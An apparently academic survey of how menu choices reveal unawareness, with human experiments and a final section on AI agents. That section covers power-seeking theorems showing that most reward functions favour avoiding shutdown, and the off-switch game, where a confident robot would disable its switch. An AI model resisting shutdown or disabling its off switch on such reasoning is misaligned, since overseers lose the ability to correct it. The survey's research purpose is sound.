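If an agent expects several tastes, the representation assigns the right relative odds to those tastes. Suppose Clara expected to want either steak or fish, and later ordered steak 60 percent of the time, fish 20 percent and salad 20 percent. We would say that she had expected steak with a probability of 75 percent and fish with 25 percent, which keeps the ratio of three to one. Economists call the rule that an agent should keep such ratios when it becomes aware of something new *reverse Bayesianism*.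 Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, apply it to a buyer who learns from a supplier that costs may be higher than any she had thought of. They make an exception for costs that she can now rule out, because the supplier's decision to tell her may itself be informative.

We can learn from Clara's orders how often she wants salad, but not how much she wants it. Having to eat steak on those evenings might mildly disappoint her or ruin her dinner. We can work out the strength of an expected taste from the ranking of menus, but Clara ranked the menus without taking her taste for salad into account.

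She could also make the opposite mistake, by paying extra for a restaurant that serves salad and then always ordering steak. This violates the first axiom. The table shows the four possible combinations:

| Salad makes the menu better beforehand | She later orders salad | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Sometimes | She expected a taste that does occur |
| No | Sometimes | Her ranking left out a taste that occurs |
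| Yes | Never | She expected a taste that doesn't occur, or likes having a choice |
| No | Never | No sign that she ever wants salad |

The third case is ambiguous. Ahn and Sarver suggest that she may value freedom of choice for its own sake, or may have been wrong about her future taste. Le Yaouanq takes the second view of people who buy a gym membership and never go. He contrasts this with Igor Kopylov's model, in which a perfectionist may pay for a worthy option that she knows she will never use.

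Showing that someone never orders salad is also harder than showing that she sometimes does. One order shows that the taste occurs, unless she was indifferent between the dishes or ordered by mistake. But as with Jonas's steak, a run of dinners without salad doesn't rule the taste out.

### Missing tastes and missing events

An advantage of this test is that the tester doesn't need a list of everything that might happen. The tester compares the agent's expectations with the tastes its later choices reveal. The tester does have to mention salad, but not the circumstances in which Clara would want it.

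The test's disadvantage is that it detects only overlooked tastes, not overlooked events. Jonas can't name any of the surprises that make him want steak, but he satisfies both axioms because he already values having it on the menu. Maya might also want steak one evening for a reason she had never considered, such as an unexpected celebration, but ordering it would look normal because she already expects to want it when she is tired. Ahn and Sarver say their representation covers only completely unforeseen contingencies, and they leave aside agents who partly sense that their understanding is incomplete.

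### Unthought of, ruled out or an accident?

Clara's ranking showed no taste for salad, yet she sometimes orders it, and there are several possible explanations. It may never have occurred to her that she might want salad. She may have considered it and given it a probability of zero. Or she may still want steak every time and order salad by accident. Her choice frequencies are the same in all three cases.

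We can look for accidental choices by adding a third item to Clara's menu, a coin toss between steak and salad. In the model, her realized tastes all obey expected utility, so she would choose the toss only if she were indifferent between steak and salad. If she picks the toss about as often as she picks the salad, she is probably choosing carelessly.

An agent may also have foreseen everything. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, describe a physician who decides which treatments to make available before she sees a patient's diagnostic report. Adding an experimental treatment to the two in the guidelines would raise the patient's expected benefit from 6 to 6.5, because she would use it in the half of cases where the report is favourable. But once everyone knows the patient's condition, people may ask why she didn't choose the treatment that would have been best, and the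 experimental one gives them more to criticize. If *K* measures how much she minds this scrutiny, the longer menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5*K* to her and the shorter one 6 − 2*K*.

When *K* is exactly 1/3, the physician is indifferent to adding a treatment that she knows she will use half the time. She therefore looks like Clara, although she has overlooked nothing. They could be distinguished using other menus, because the physician would object to adding a treatment that she would never choose but that might look good in hindsight, whereas Ahn and Sarver assume that an extra option never makes a menu worse.

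To separate unawareness from a probability of zero, we need choices that depend on the event itself. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the example of someone buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The buyer can choose among three contracts, which differ only in the fine print:

| Contract | Lawsuit | No lawsuit | As seen by a buyer who never thinks of a lawsuit |
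|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the buyer is responsible for the lawsuit | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2: the seller is responsible | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3: the seller is responsible, but the buyer pays extra if there is no lawsuit | 100 | 80 | 100 |

A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but doesn't want contract 3. A buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three, which no probability can explain. If the buyer cares only about the average payoff and gives the lawsuit a probability *p*, contract 1 is worth 100 − 20*p* and contract 3 is worth 80 + 20*p*. For both to be worth 100, *p* would have to be both zero and one.

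Schipper uses the family of richer and poorer sets of states he introduced with Heifetz and Meier, and gives the buyer a separate ranking of contracts for each set. For the unaware buyer, the probability of a lawsuit is undefined. A modeller could predict the same choices by assigning probability zero to both "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", but Schipper argues that these zeros couldn't be the buyer's own beliefs, since nobody can think "I give this probability zero because I am unaware of it".

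The test works only if the buyer misses the clause about the lawsuit. A careful reader of contract 3 would learn that a lawsuit was possible, so the test could end the unawareness it was meant to find. Schipper notes that the buyer's choices might still provide evidence of that unawareness. Suppose she prefers offer *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, but then notices something in *h* and prefers *h* to *f*. These preferences form a cycle. If she now also prefers *g* to *f*, reversing her first preference, the cycle disappears. This suggests that she became aware of something between choices, but doesn't show what it was.

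The clause would be even harder to miss in a restaurant booking. Suppose Clara orders salad on very hot evenings. We could instead use the uninformative remark from the first section and tell her, before she books, that the evening might or might not be hot. If she then started to want salad on the menu, this would suggest that she hadn't thought of hot evenings. But we would have to know that heat was the reason, and she might also change her mind because she had known the evening could be hot but hadn't worked out what she would want to eat.

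### When the later choice is the mistake

So far we have assumed that Clara is right to order salad when she wants it. If she had ordered cake instead, we might say that she gave in to temptation. Le Yaouanq's theory covers such cases. He assumes that the agent knows which option is better but may later choose the worse one, and he measures whether the agent predicts this correctly.

Suppose Vera values going to the gym at 10 and staying at home at 0, but knows that she may stay at home. We offer her a device that will send her to the gym with probability κ and otherwise keep her at home. If she is indifferent between the device and a free choice when κ is 80 percent, she must expect to go 80 percent of the time. If she then goes half the time, she has overestimated how often she would go by 30 percentage points. She would refuse the device if κ were 70 percent, although it would get her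 to the gym more often than she will go by herself.

Le Yaouanq extends these comparisons to longer menus and proves that they identify both accurate and overoptimistic agents. An agent that predicts its behaviour correctly accepts every device that would improve on that behaviour and rejects every one that would worsen it. An overoptimistic agent, which he calls *naive*, also rejects every harmful device, but it rejects some helpful ones too.

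This method can detect when someone has misjudged how likely a choice is, which Ahn and Sarver's axioms cannot. If Clara thought she had a 1 percent chance of wanting salad, she would value having it on the menu and satisfy both axioms, even if she later ordered it one time in five. Le Yaouanq can compare such expectations with behaviour because he assumes that Vera always considers the gym better by the same amount. The value of a free choice then depends only on how often she expects to go.

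*Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Ahn, Iijima, Le Yaouanq and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler definition. An agent is sophisticated if it is indifferent between a menu and a commitment to its actual distribution of choices from that menu, and naive if it prefers the menu.

By this definition, Clara is naive. Suppose that when she books, she values steak at 10 and salad at 4. The menu with both is worth 10 to her, because she expects to order steak. Committing to a 4/5 chance of steak and a 1/5 chance of salad is worth only 8.8, so she prefers the menu. The same behaviour therefore has two explanations: she failed to foresee a good reason for wanting salad, or she underestimated a temptation. In the first case she benefits from having salad on the menu, and in the second she would be better off without it. To choose between these explanations,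 we have to decide whether her earlier or later judgement is better.

Le Yaouanq shows that mixing the two cases can make an accurate agent look naive. Suppose Vera is ill one day in five, and on those days going to the gym is worse by 10 than staying at home. On healthy days it is better by 10, but she goes only half the time. She therefore goes on 40 percent of days overall, as she predicts. A commitment to go every day is worth 8 − 2 = 6 to her, and a free choice is worth 4, so she is indifferent between a free choice and a device with a κ of two thirds. We would wrongly conclude that she expected to go on 67 percent of days.

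If we can observe whether she is ill, we can avoid this by testing her separately for healthy days. Otherwise, Le Yaouanq recommends studying lapses nobody would approve of beforehand, such as forgetting to collect a payment. Excessive pessimism is harder to establish because someone who commits more than her behaviour seems to justify may want to avoid the effort of resisting temptation.

A larger error about one's own future preferences does not always do more harm. Sarver (2024) gives an example in *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete*. Two people each have $100 in savings, which they can lock up at 2 percent interest or keep accessible at 3 percent. When the time comes, the first will put no value on future money, though he expects to value a future dollar at 90 cents. The second will value it at 90 cents but expects to value it at 98. Both will spend their savings at once if they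 can. The first foresees this, because he expects to value a future $1.03 at only about 93 cents today, so he locks up his money and ends up with $102. The second expects to save, so he keeps access, spends everything and gets only his $100, although the first was much further off about his own preferences.

### How this complements the refusal of plans

Later choices can reveal what an agent overlooked without knowing it. An agent that knows it may be missing something can reveal this by refusing every contingent plan. Clara would accept the plan "steak whatever happens" and ask for no compensation, so Piermont's test would not detect her oversight until she ordered the salad. Hal would ask for $2 to give up a later choice of phone, even if no new phone ever appeared. The same agent can show both patterns. Hal may suspect that there is a phone he can't name and also not realize that he will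 soon care about battery life.

Piermont's test gives an answer before any overlooked event happens, which is useful if the event would be a disaster. To use later choices, we have to wait for the event, and the agent may then learn from it. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that this makes their data hard to collect, since the agent may rank menus differently once it discovers what it had overlooked. After her first salad, Clara may start booking restaurants that serve it. We could instead ask many people to rank the menus and then observe one dinner for each person, but if a fifth of them ordered salad, we wouldn't know whether everyone sometimes wants it or a few people always do.

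The salad may also make Clara suspect that she has missed other things, and Piermont's test could then detect her suspicion. But if an overlooked event never happens and the agent never suspects that anything is missing, neither test will reveal the oversight.

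## What do experiments on people show?

Maya, Jonas and Clara are invented, so their choices fit their stories. Experiments with real people can show how common a taste for larger menus is and rule out some of the reasons for it. It is harder to find out whether people who want a larger menu suspect they have overlooked something.

### A choice of contracts

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A Low contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums and a High contract paid 40 cents for 50. A Flex contract offered both targets, so the worker could decide while working when to stop. Everyone worked under all three contracts and then made a series of choices between them for a final round. Some choices came with a small side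 payment, so a worker who turned down an extra cent to get Flex instead of High must have strictly preferred Flex.

Of the 239 workers, 115 gave answers that suggested they weren't paying attention, such as turning down 50 cents for a contract that could earn them at most 40. Among the other 124, 43 (35 percent) were willing to pay for Flex over each of the other contracts. Another 7 (6 percent) were willing to pay for a smaller menu, which violates monotonicity. Of the rest, 40 liked one target better and didn't mind whether the other was on offer, 23 had no strict preferences, and 11 contradicted themselves. The share willing to pay for Flex was 43 percent before Dean and McNeill removed the inattentive workers, so careless answers probably inflate it. But random answers would have produced a share of 6 or 17 percent, depending on how we model them, so carelessness doesn't explain most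 of the 35 percent.

Workers who had been too slow to finish 50 sums wanted Flex less often than the others (17 percent against 39 percent). This is evidence against the idea that workers wanted it because they feared running out of time.

Dean and McNeill also ran a version with 149 new workers, 61 of whom passed a stricter attention check. Earning 40 cents took either 30 or 70 sums, and in some contracts the computer picked one of these numbers at random after the worker chose the contract but before work began. When the 40-cent target was random, 41 percent wanted Flex, compared with 23 percent when they knew it would be 30 and 16 percent when they knew it would be 70. Someone who just likes having two targets should want Flex equally in all three cases, so a love of choice can't explain the increase, though it may explain some of the remaining demand. The experimenters had fully described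 the uncertainty, so the result supports Kreps's 1979 reading, in which people are unsure about things they can describe, but isn't evidence for or against his later reading.

The experiment also tested Ahn and Sarver's link between wanting an option and using it. Workers who would pay to add the 20-sum target to a contract were more likely to stop there when they had Flex (37 percent against 9 percent). Those who would pay to add the 50-sum target were more likely to reach it (77 percent against 42 percent). This fits the theory, but a worker who knows they will always prefer 20 sums would also pay for that target and use it.

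The 43 workers who wanted flexibility are more informative. Under Flex, 12 of them did 20 sums, 28 did 50 and 3 did neither. But Dean and McNeill used only one round of Flex for each worker, so we can't tell whether each of them would sometimes stop at 20 and sometimes go on to 50. Perhaps 12 always stop at 20, 28 always go on to 50, and all of them like having a choice.

The workers also did these rounds before they ranked the contracts. They already knew how tiring the sums were, so there was little about the task that they could fail to foresee. Clara, by contrast, booked her restaurant before she discovered that she sometimes wanted salad.

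### When people want fewer options

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tempted 120 participants at New York University to read a story during a paid task. Each participant first wrote down a strange event from their life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. Participants then spent 45 minutes watching a number that changed every second, and earned $2 each time they entered it correctly at one of five random prompts. Anyone who read the winning story during the task would be paid for only four prompts.

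Before the task, the participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and the chance to decide during the task. The most common ranking, chosen by 43 people, put no access first, deciding later second and certain access last. Another 41 put deciding later first. Toussaert then asked how much money or extra time on the task they would give up to get a menu they had ranked higher. If we count only the preferences for which people would give up money or time, these numbers fall to 28 and 20.

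The table compares the two experiments. Its last row is a minimum for Toussaert, because she doesn't list every ranking separately.

| | Dean and McNeill | Toussaert, by ranking | Toussaert, by willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 124 | 120 | 120 |
| Prefer the larger menu to both of its parts | 35% | 34% | 17% |
| Prefer a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it | 6% | at least 49% | at least 38% |

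Monotonicity therefore seems to depend a great deal on what is on the menu. Nearly everyone who chose between targets for arithmetic satisfied it, but a large minority violated it when the menu included a distraction.

Fear of giving in doesn't explain why 43 people wanted the story out of reach. Toussaert paid them $2 if they correctly guessed what someone with the same ranking would do when given the choice, and only one of the 43 guessed that this person would read the story. She also gave many people the choice regardless of their ranking, so she could observe those who would rather not have had it. One of the 27 people in this group who could read the story did so, compared with 15 of the 60 others who had the choice.

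Among the 43, those who were interested in the story also offered more to remove the choice, an average of 20 cents against 7 cents for the rest. We would expect this if resisting temptation takes effort, as Gul and Pesendorfer assume. Anticipated regret is harder to rule out, because the more curious someone is, the more she may expect to regret not reading the story.

The people whose first choice was to decide later are more relevant here. Of the 33 who then had the choice, only five read the story. Some may have wanted to find out how boring the task was before deciding. But one wrote that they were undecided and had put off the decision, and another wanted some say in which menu they would get. Neither comment suggests that the writer suspected something was missing from the list. An undecided person may want flexibility just to have more time to think, even if she expects no new information.

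Le Lec and Tarroux (2020), in *On Attitudes to Choice*, found a more general dislike of choice. People typically valued a menu less than its best item alone. Their earlier working paper, *On attitude towards choice*, measured this by asking how much money people would accept in place of a menu.

This is the opposite of what Kreps's model predicts, so some other motive must have outweighed any uncertainty about tastes. Temptation, regret or the effort of choosing could have done this, and we can't tell which from the valuations alone. The valuations also don't show that people thought their lists were complete, because someone who suspects she has missed something may still value a menu below its best item if her dislike of choosing is strong enough.

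The same person may also like choice in one menu and dislike it in another. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, suspected that this depends on whether and when people can compare the options. They found that attitudes varied from menu to menu and depended on how people ranked the items. If so, the 35 percent in Dean and McNeill's experiment applies to arithmetic contracts, and we shouldn't expect the same share elsewhere.

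### Forgetting to log in

Le Yaouanq studied a separate question, whether people foresee their own behaviour, using a task in which nobody's tastes should change. He offered 171 people on Mechanical Turk 40 cents a day for ten days to log in to a website. Everyone would rather have 40 cents than nothing, so people who missed a day had most likely forgotten.

Before the ten days began, Le Yaouanq offered to change the rule for one day, which the computer would pick at random. On that day, participants would receive the 40 cents with a fixed probability, whether or not they logged in. The offer works like the device that would send Vera to the gym. By varying the probability in steps of five points, he could work out how often each person expected to remember.

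On average, people acted as if they would log in on 82 to 86 percent of days, but they logged in on only 58 percent. By this measure, 56 percent were too optimistic, 29 percent were right and 15 percent were too pessimistic. All but one of the 50 who were right logged in either every day or never. Le Yaouanq cites a similar result that Keith Ericson found over a period of months. Ericson's participants acted as if they had a 76 percent chance of remembering to send an email that would earn them $20, but only 53 percent sent it.

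Some of the apparent mistakes may be bad luck. Suppose a participant thinks she is equally likely to remember every day or to forget the whole experiment. She would correctly estimate her average at 50 percent, but she would end up at either 0 or 100 and look mistaken. Even allowing for beliefs like this, Le Yaouanq could reject, at the 1 percent level, the hypothesis that fewer than 47 percent of the participants were too optimistic.

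Another possibility is that people like to control the outcome and so turn down lotteries that would have paid them more. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Those who seemed too optimistic overestimated their chance of logging in by 51 percentage points on average, so they would have had to give up about 20 of the 40 cents just to feel in control.

But overestimating your memory is different from failing to think of something. Le Yaouanq told participants that he wouldn't remind them and suggested that they set a reminder themselves, so they knew they might forget. Most of them acted as if there was some chance of forgetting, but a smaller one than there really was. Twenty people acted as if they were certain to remember every day and then missed at least one. They are the closest to Clara, whose ranking left out a taste that she turned out to have. But they had just been told about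 reminders, so they had probably dismissed the possibility of forgetting rather than never thought of it.

We also don't know why people forgot. Someone may have known that she could miss a day but not foreseen the power cut or sick child that made her miss it. Like Jonas, she would have had the outcome on her list but not the event. The experiment measures only how well people predict the outcome.

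### Doors that close

People may also give up earnings to keep options that are worth very little to them. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Clicking inside a room earned a few cents, while clicking on a door to change rooms used up a click and earned nothing. For some players, the doors stayed open throughout. For others, every click shrank the doors to the rooms they weren't in, and a door disappeared for good after 15 clicks unless they visited its room.

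In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. A click in any room earned 3 cents on average, so the best strategy was to stay in one room. Players whose doors stayed open changed rooms 7.5 times on average and earned about 8 percent less than they would have by staying in one room. Players whose doors could disappear changed rooms 16.7 times on average and earned about 14 percent less.

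Players in the first experiment could reasonably have worried about missing an unforeseen jackpot, because nobody had told them what the rooms paid. So in a second experiment with 105 people, some players had an unpaid practice game first. Others learned that all three rooms paid the same on average and saw graphs of the possible payments. These players still changed rooms more if the doors could disappear. Those with disappearing doors kept visiting their least favourite room until about the 27th of 50 clicks, compared with the 10th for those whose doors stayed open. They were also more likely to enter a room, click once and go straight back, which uses two clicks for very little information.

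Shin and Ariely then charged some players 3 cents for every change of room. Again, disappearing doors led to more switching. Shin and Ariely describe the fee as doubling the cost of a switch, but according to their table of payments, an average click in this version earned 10 cents. If so, the fee added only 30 percent to the cost, so this is a weaker test than their description suggests.

The last experiment, with 91 people, is the most useful for us. Some players could bring back a door after it had disappeared, and for one group this was free. Players in that group had no practical reason to keep visiting the other rooms, because they could return to any of them as easily as if the doors had stayed open.

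| Doors | Average changes of room |
|---|---|
| Stay open | 6.1 |
| Disappear for good | 12.8 |
| Disappear, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Disappear, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Disappear, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

Players who could bring doors back for free changed rooms significantly more than those whose doors stayed open, and about as much as those whose doors disappeared for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people disliked seeing an option disappear more than they valued being able to use it later. With only about 18 people in each group, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest additional effect of flexibility. Some players may also not have understood that they could restore a lost door for free.

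If Shin and Ariely are right, no list of future tastes can explain this behaviour. In a menu model, the value of a menu depends only on what is on it, and players with permanent doors had the same rooms available as players who could bring doors back for free. This is a problem for Piermont's test, because Hal's price for giving up a later choice of phone may include compensation for the unpleasantness of losing the choice. He could then ask for $2 even if he was sure he had heard of every phone.

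### An outcome nobody mentioned

In the experiments described so far, participants never encountered anything that the experimenters had kept off the list. Economists have also run experiments in which participants do encounter something unlisted, mostly to test reverse Bayesianism.

Suppose someone watches balls come out of an urn and estimates that 60 percent are blue and 30 percent are green, which leaves 10 percent for anything else. Then a red ball appears. Under the rule, she can lower both estimates but should keep blue twice as likely as green. In two experiments broadly like this, people didn't systematically depart from the rule, although they made some well-known mistakes in ordinary belief updating.

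This is modest support for reverse Bayesianism, since a small departure from the rule could go unnoticed. Some tests of the rule are also easy to pass. If people know that an urn holds equal numbers of white and black marbles, then learn that someone has added red ones, they can see that white and black are still equally likely without any general method for dealing with surprises.

Even a clear violation would not show that people had reacted badly. Schipper (2025) points out that someone who is even slightly unsure of her original probabilities may replace them when she becomes aware of something new. She may then seem to break the rule even if she applies it to every set of probabilities she had considered.

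More importantly for our question, when people assigned probabilities, they generally didn't allow for outcomes they had neither seen nor been told about. They behaved more like Leo, who doesn't suspect that he has overlooked anything, than like Hal, who does.

If this were true in general, few people would want larger menus out of a suspicion that their lists were incomplete. But urn experiments are unusual, because a participant who is asked for the probability of each colour may reasonably assume that she has seen all the colours that matter. Hal has a much better reason to expect another new phone, because he has watched new ones come out for years.

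After an unforeseen outcome, some people thought further surprises more likely and others thought them less likely. Karni and Vierø's examples of explorers and biologists show that either response can make sense, so we can't assume that someone who has just been surprised will want more flexibility. To find out, we would have to measure both people's beliefs and their demand for flexibility before and after the surprise.

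### Testing contingent plans

None of these experiments let people write any contingent plan they liked and then say how much they would pay to decide later instead. Piermont's procedure would. But a single price from each person wouldn't tell us much, because people may also pay to decide later if they dislike losing options, enjoy having a choice or find plans tiring to write. A good experiment would keep these motives the same for everyone and vary only how complete people think the list of contingencies is.

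Suppose participants can win one of four prizes, each with a cash value that depends on which of three colours a computer will draw next week. They know the values, so their moods don't matter. Each person writes a plan naming a prize for each colour, and the computer carries it out, so nobody has to trust another person to follow the instructions. Each then names the smallest payment they would accept to be bound by the plan instead of choosing next week.

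Before this, everyone plays ten practice rounds. In the first group, the list always contains every prize. In the second group, a more valuable prize that wasn't on the list appears in two of the rounds. The experimenter says nothing to either group about whether the list for the final round is complete. Both groups then face the same final decision. If the first group asks for $1 on average and the second for $1.80, the extra 80 cents is our best estimate of what the surprises added.

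The second group's higher price might still be a reaction to variable prizes rather than to an incomplete list. To check this, a third group would see the extra prize just as often, but would know about it from the start and could name it in their plans. If the second group asks for more because they suspect there is something they can't name, the third group should ask for about as little as the first. If the third group also asks for $1.80, that suspicion doesn't explain the higher price.

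The rules would have to limit plans to prizes on the list. Otherwise someone in the second group could write "any new prize, if it is worth more", and would have no reason to wait. Participants would also need careful instructions and practice at writing plans, because nearly half of Dean and McNeill's workers failed a simple attention check, and writing a plan is harder than choosing between two contracts.

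We could also test for the dislike of losing options that Shin and Ariely found. Half the people in each group would start with the right to choose next week and say what they would sell it for. The other half would start with a binding plan and say what they would pay for the right to choose. The right is worth the same to both halves, so suspicion alone should produce similar prices. If the sellers in every group ask for much more than the buyers offer, a large part of the sellers' price reflects their reluctance to give up the right.

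## What does keeping options open reveal about an AI agent?

The designers of some AI agents specified the agent's objective and which states and actions it considers. We therefore know what such an agent foresees before we watch it choose, which we don't know with people. This lets us check whether its preference for keeping options open tells us anything about its foresight.

### Most goals favour open options

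The best-known result of this kind is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies Markov decision processes. In these, an agent moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions, and each state gives it a reward. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the agent as much reward as possible.

Suppose a robot at a fork can go left to a hall with one room or right to a hall with two. It will stay for good in whichever room it enters, and only that room's reward matters. We know that the three rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3, but not which is which. The best room is on the right in four of the six possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove much more general versions of this. Roughly, if one action leaves the agent with a copy of every option that another would leave, and perhaps some extra ones, the first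 action is optimal in at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid it.

They measure the agent's power in a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R* is a reward function, *V*(*s*, *R*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E averages over reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* already, because the agent has no control over it. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a state that the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay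 or move for good to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

This has the same form as Kreps's formula, which also adds up the best available utility under each possible taste. But Kreps derives the tastes from the agent's own ranking of menus, while here the analyst supplies the reward functions. The robot may be certain of its own reward function. Suppose the rooms on the right are worth 3 and 1. The robot goes right, and if we brick up the room worth 1, it loses nothing and would have given up nothing to stop us. Like a diner who is certain of her taste, it values a menu exactly as much as the best item on it. The theorem helps us predict which way the robot will turn, but we can't use it to learn what the robot is unsure of.

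A robot with a known goal may still want to keep both rooms available if one might flood. But its optimal policy already specifies what to do in each case, so the robot would lose nothing by committing to that contingent plan in advance.

Several philosophers have questioned how much such theorems predict. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we draw at random. Sia sees one prize a day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one. The probability that she waits on the first day is 4/5, because four of the five prizes come later. So random desires favour choices that allow more choices later, but Gallow shows that such choices can put her survival at risk. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and if she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she will probably play, since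 most possible plans begin that way. Gallow also points out that a longer menu takes more time to consider.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to the menu models. He treats a decision tree as the set of lotteries an agent could bring about by following different strategies, which is a menu like those of Dekel and colleagues. If one tree offers everything that another does and more, no goal favours the smaller one. But if each offers something the other lacks, the choice may depend on the goal. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that most goals favour can rank all of an agent's options, so we often can't predict its choice without knowing something about what it wants. He expects better predictions for agents with a chance of nearly absolute power.

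Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the law. Trained agents also differ from optimal ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and Turner has argued, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), that trained policies don't optimize reward.

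These objections concern whether real agents will keep their options open. Even where the theorem holds exactly, it helps little with our question, because the agent in it has overlooked nothing.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Other agents are themselves uncertain about their goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how good a certain action would be for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to her, and she knows which:

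| Robot's choice | Action is good for her | Action is bad for her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The robot gains 1 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this gain to the value of information, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

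The robot prefers a menu with both "go ahead" and "off" to a menu with only one of them. It therefore acts like Maya, who wanted both fish and steak on the menu because she had foreseen two moods. The robot has also foreseen both of its states, and it can write a plan today that covers them: "go ahead if she allows it, and otherwise switch off".

Whether the robot waits also depends on how much it trusts her judgement. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *q* in either case, waiting is worth 2 − 3*q*, so the robot will wait only if she errs less than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and it would rather disable the switch if it expects her to make any mistakes. *The AI off-switch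 problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the similar conclusion that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait only if it expects to learn something from her. Otherwise, it could replace the two possible payoffs with their average of 1 and act at once.

Now suppose the robot has overlooked the bad case and thinks the action is worth either 4 or 1, with equal probability. Acting at once then seems worth 2½. If it expects her to make a mistake one time in ten, waiting seems worth only 2¼, so it acts. This robot foresees less than the first one and therefore keeps fewer options open.

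Its designers could fix this by adding a 10 percent chance of "something I haven't thought of", with a payoff of −20. Acting at once would then be worth ¼ and waiting about 1.8, so the robot would wait. It would resemble Jonas, who expected surprises he couldn't name. We could learn this from its code but not from its choice to wait, because the robot that had foreseen both payoffs would make the same choice.

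### Penalties for irreversible effects

An agent may also avoid irreversible actions because its designers penalize them. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for taking a short cut that will break a vase, or 8 for going round. If the designers subtract 5 for any damage it can't undo, the short cut yields only 5, so the robot goes round. It gives up 2 to keep the vase intact, although it has no use for the vase and doesn't expect to have one. With a penalty of 1, it would break the vase. Its caution therefore reflects the size of the penalty, not what the robot foresees.

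Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more refined method, which penalizes an agent for side effects that make other states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies AI agents' actions by whether they are reversible, cites this method.

The delivery robot gives something up to keep an option it will never use, like a diner who values freedom of choice for its own sake. Its designers may have had a better reason for building it this way. They could have listed vases, carpets and cats as things not to damage, but a general penalty also covers things they forgot to list. If that was their reason, the robot's behaviour is evidence that the designers knew they might overlook something, not that the robot did.

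A robot may spare the vase even without a penalty for breaking it. Turner and colleagues point out that breaking it immediately would reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend to avoid doing so. An observer who sees only the intact vase can't tell whether the robot would have been penalized for breaking it, expected to need it, or had a goal that was easier to reach by going around it.

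### An agent that looks for actions it doesn't know

The agents discussed so far knew all the actions available to them. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study an agent that is unaware of some of its possible actions. For example, someone playing a video game for the first time may not know all the moves. They think undiscovered states are less of a problem, because an agent that reaches a new state can learn about it with standard methods, whereas it can't try an action it has never thought of.

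They therefore add a special action called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may make the agent aware of a new action. An agent has reason to explore only if it suspects it is missing something, and it then has to decide how long to keep looking.

The answer depends on how the chance of a discovery changes after each failure. If someone is looking for the on/off button on a new phone, the chance rises as she rules out places. If she is looking for a proof, it may fall, because each failure makes her more doubtful that there is one. The table shows how likely it is that an agent still hasn't found the one missing action, for two ways in which the chance of success on attempt *t* might fall:

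| Attempts | Chance of success is 1/(*t* + 1) | Chance of success is 1/(*t* + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |

In the first case, the agent will almost certainly find the action if it keeps trying. In the second, the chance that it never will stays above one half. Halpern and colleagues prove that whether an agent can learn to act nearly optimally depends on the sum of the chances of success over all attempts. If each chance is below one and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much that action would earn. Someone may know, for example, that a proof of P ≠ NP would be very valuable without knowing how to prove it. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm learns to act nearly optimally, though it may take a very long time if the sum grows slowly.

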